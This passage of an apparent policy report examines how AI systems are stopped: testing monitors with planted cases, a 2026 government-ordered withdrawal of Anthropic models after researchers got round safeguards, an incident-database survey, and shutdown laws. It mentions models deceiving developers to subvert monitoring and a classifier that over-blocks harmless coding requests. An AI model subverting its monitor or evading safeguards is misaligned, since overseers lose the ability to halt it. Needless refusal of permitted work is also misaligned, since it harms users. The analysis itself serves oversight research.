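A monitor that catches its usual 95% of planted cases would pass the first stage about 92% of the time, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 70% would pass only about 4%. The full sequence adds at least half an hour, which is too long for a 40-second crash. After a short outage with a known cause, the company could require only the planted cases and the check of saved plans.

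In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two AI models after a US government order on foreign nationals, with no agreed conditions for restoring them. On 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

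The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the call and four and a half hours after the order. Anthropic was also disputing the decision with officials that day, so these times don't show how quickly its engineers could have disabled the models.

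Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and a US government testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

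The order gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The company argued that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the finding didn't justify a recall. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also told Axios the response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

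Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses by how much they let an attacker do, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. An agreed score could help a government decide when to order a stop, and help a developer show that the reason for the order no longer applies. Perez recommends that emergency orders expire unless the authority renews them, and that each order state the conditions for resuming and who can certify that the developer has met them.

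The Fable 5 case concerned a disputed safeguard, not a monitoring failure. The example company can still do as was done there and test the repair against the problem that caused the halt, then restore access to a limited group first.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied how often harmful AI systems get stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set beforehand and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

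In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (about 80%), nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241 incidents. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

Of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred, 340 had an existing stop that somebody could have used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. The missing part was legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126. For agents, though, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical. The example company therefore has more reason to worry about whether its stop mechanism works than about whether it has the authority to use it.

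The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, so it isn't the overall failure rate of stop mechanisms. A system that halts before doing harm may never appear in the database. Many entries involve deepfakes or misinformation, where stopping means something different than it does for a coding agent. Under the rules for categorizing incidents, harmful AI-generated content spread through platforms also counted as a legal gap, which raises the legal share.

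The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification of five. The broad result holds for the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, of which 82.6% had no stop. But the survey doesn't measure how often a lost monitoring signal leads to harm.

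### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give human overseers a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A separate rule requires a company using such a system to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. According to Perez, no public authority can order the use of the stop button.

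The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It states that backup or fail-safe plans "may" be part of the solution, so it doesn't require them.

Neither requirement applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

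For AI in machinery, the EU is moving those requirements into its machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The example company's coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category unless the company used them for a purpose on the Act's list.

South Korean law explicitly lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer or provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into the function but adds no power to stop a running system.

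The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to shut a model down, stop it from producing outputs, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. It would cover companies that offer AI models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action after a "covered incident", such as interference with a shutdown order or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would then verify that it had.

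The bill has its own default. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The bill sets no conditions for restarting. In early October, Perez reported that the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law.

### When monitoring is lost

Perez also reviewed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: two from China, two from Korea, and one each from the EU, Vietnam and California. Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law target an AI system in operation. The others mainly affect a service or its use. None of the seven sets out the order in which to stop the parts of an AI system, or who may authorise its return to service.

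The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. The 40 include 13 similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a stop requirement. Without them, the share with binding requirements rises from 17.5% to about 26%. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, and says the list is probably incomplete.

None of the seven specifies what must happen when monitoring is lost. Their triggers include a serious incident, an imminent danger to life, illegal content and a breach of the rules, and a monitor can crash without meeting any of them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to subvert monitoring, but it doesn't give any authority the power to halt the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system that subverts its monitor, but not a monitor that fails by itself.

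Transport rules are more specific. A train with an alerter and a car under Regulation 157 must both stop if the driver doesn't respond. NIST's security control for lost contact between components is closer to AI monitoring, but it lets the organisation choose the response.

The Act doesn't explicitly require a company to suspend an AI system when its monitor stops reporting. A European regulator could argue that the loss of monitoring gives the company reason to think the system presents a risk, and that it must then suspend the system. The duty to suspend won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a company running AI agents has to choose its own default for when monitoring fails, unless a contract or industry rules set one.
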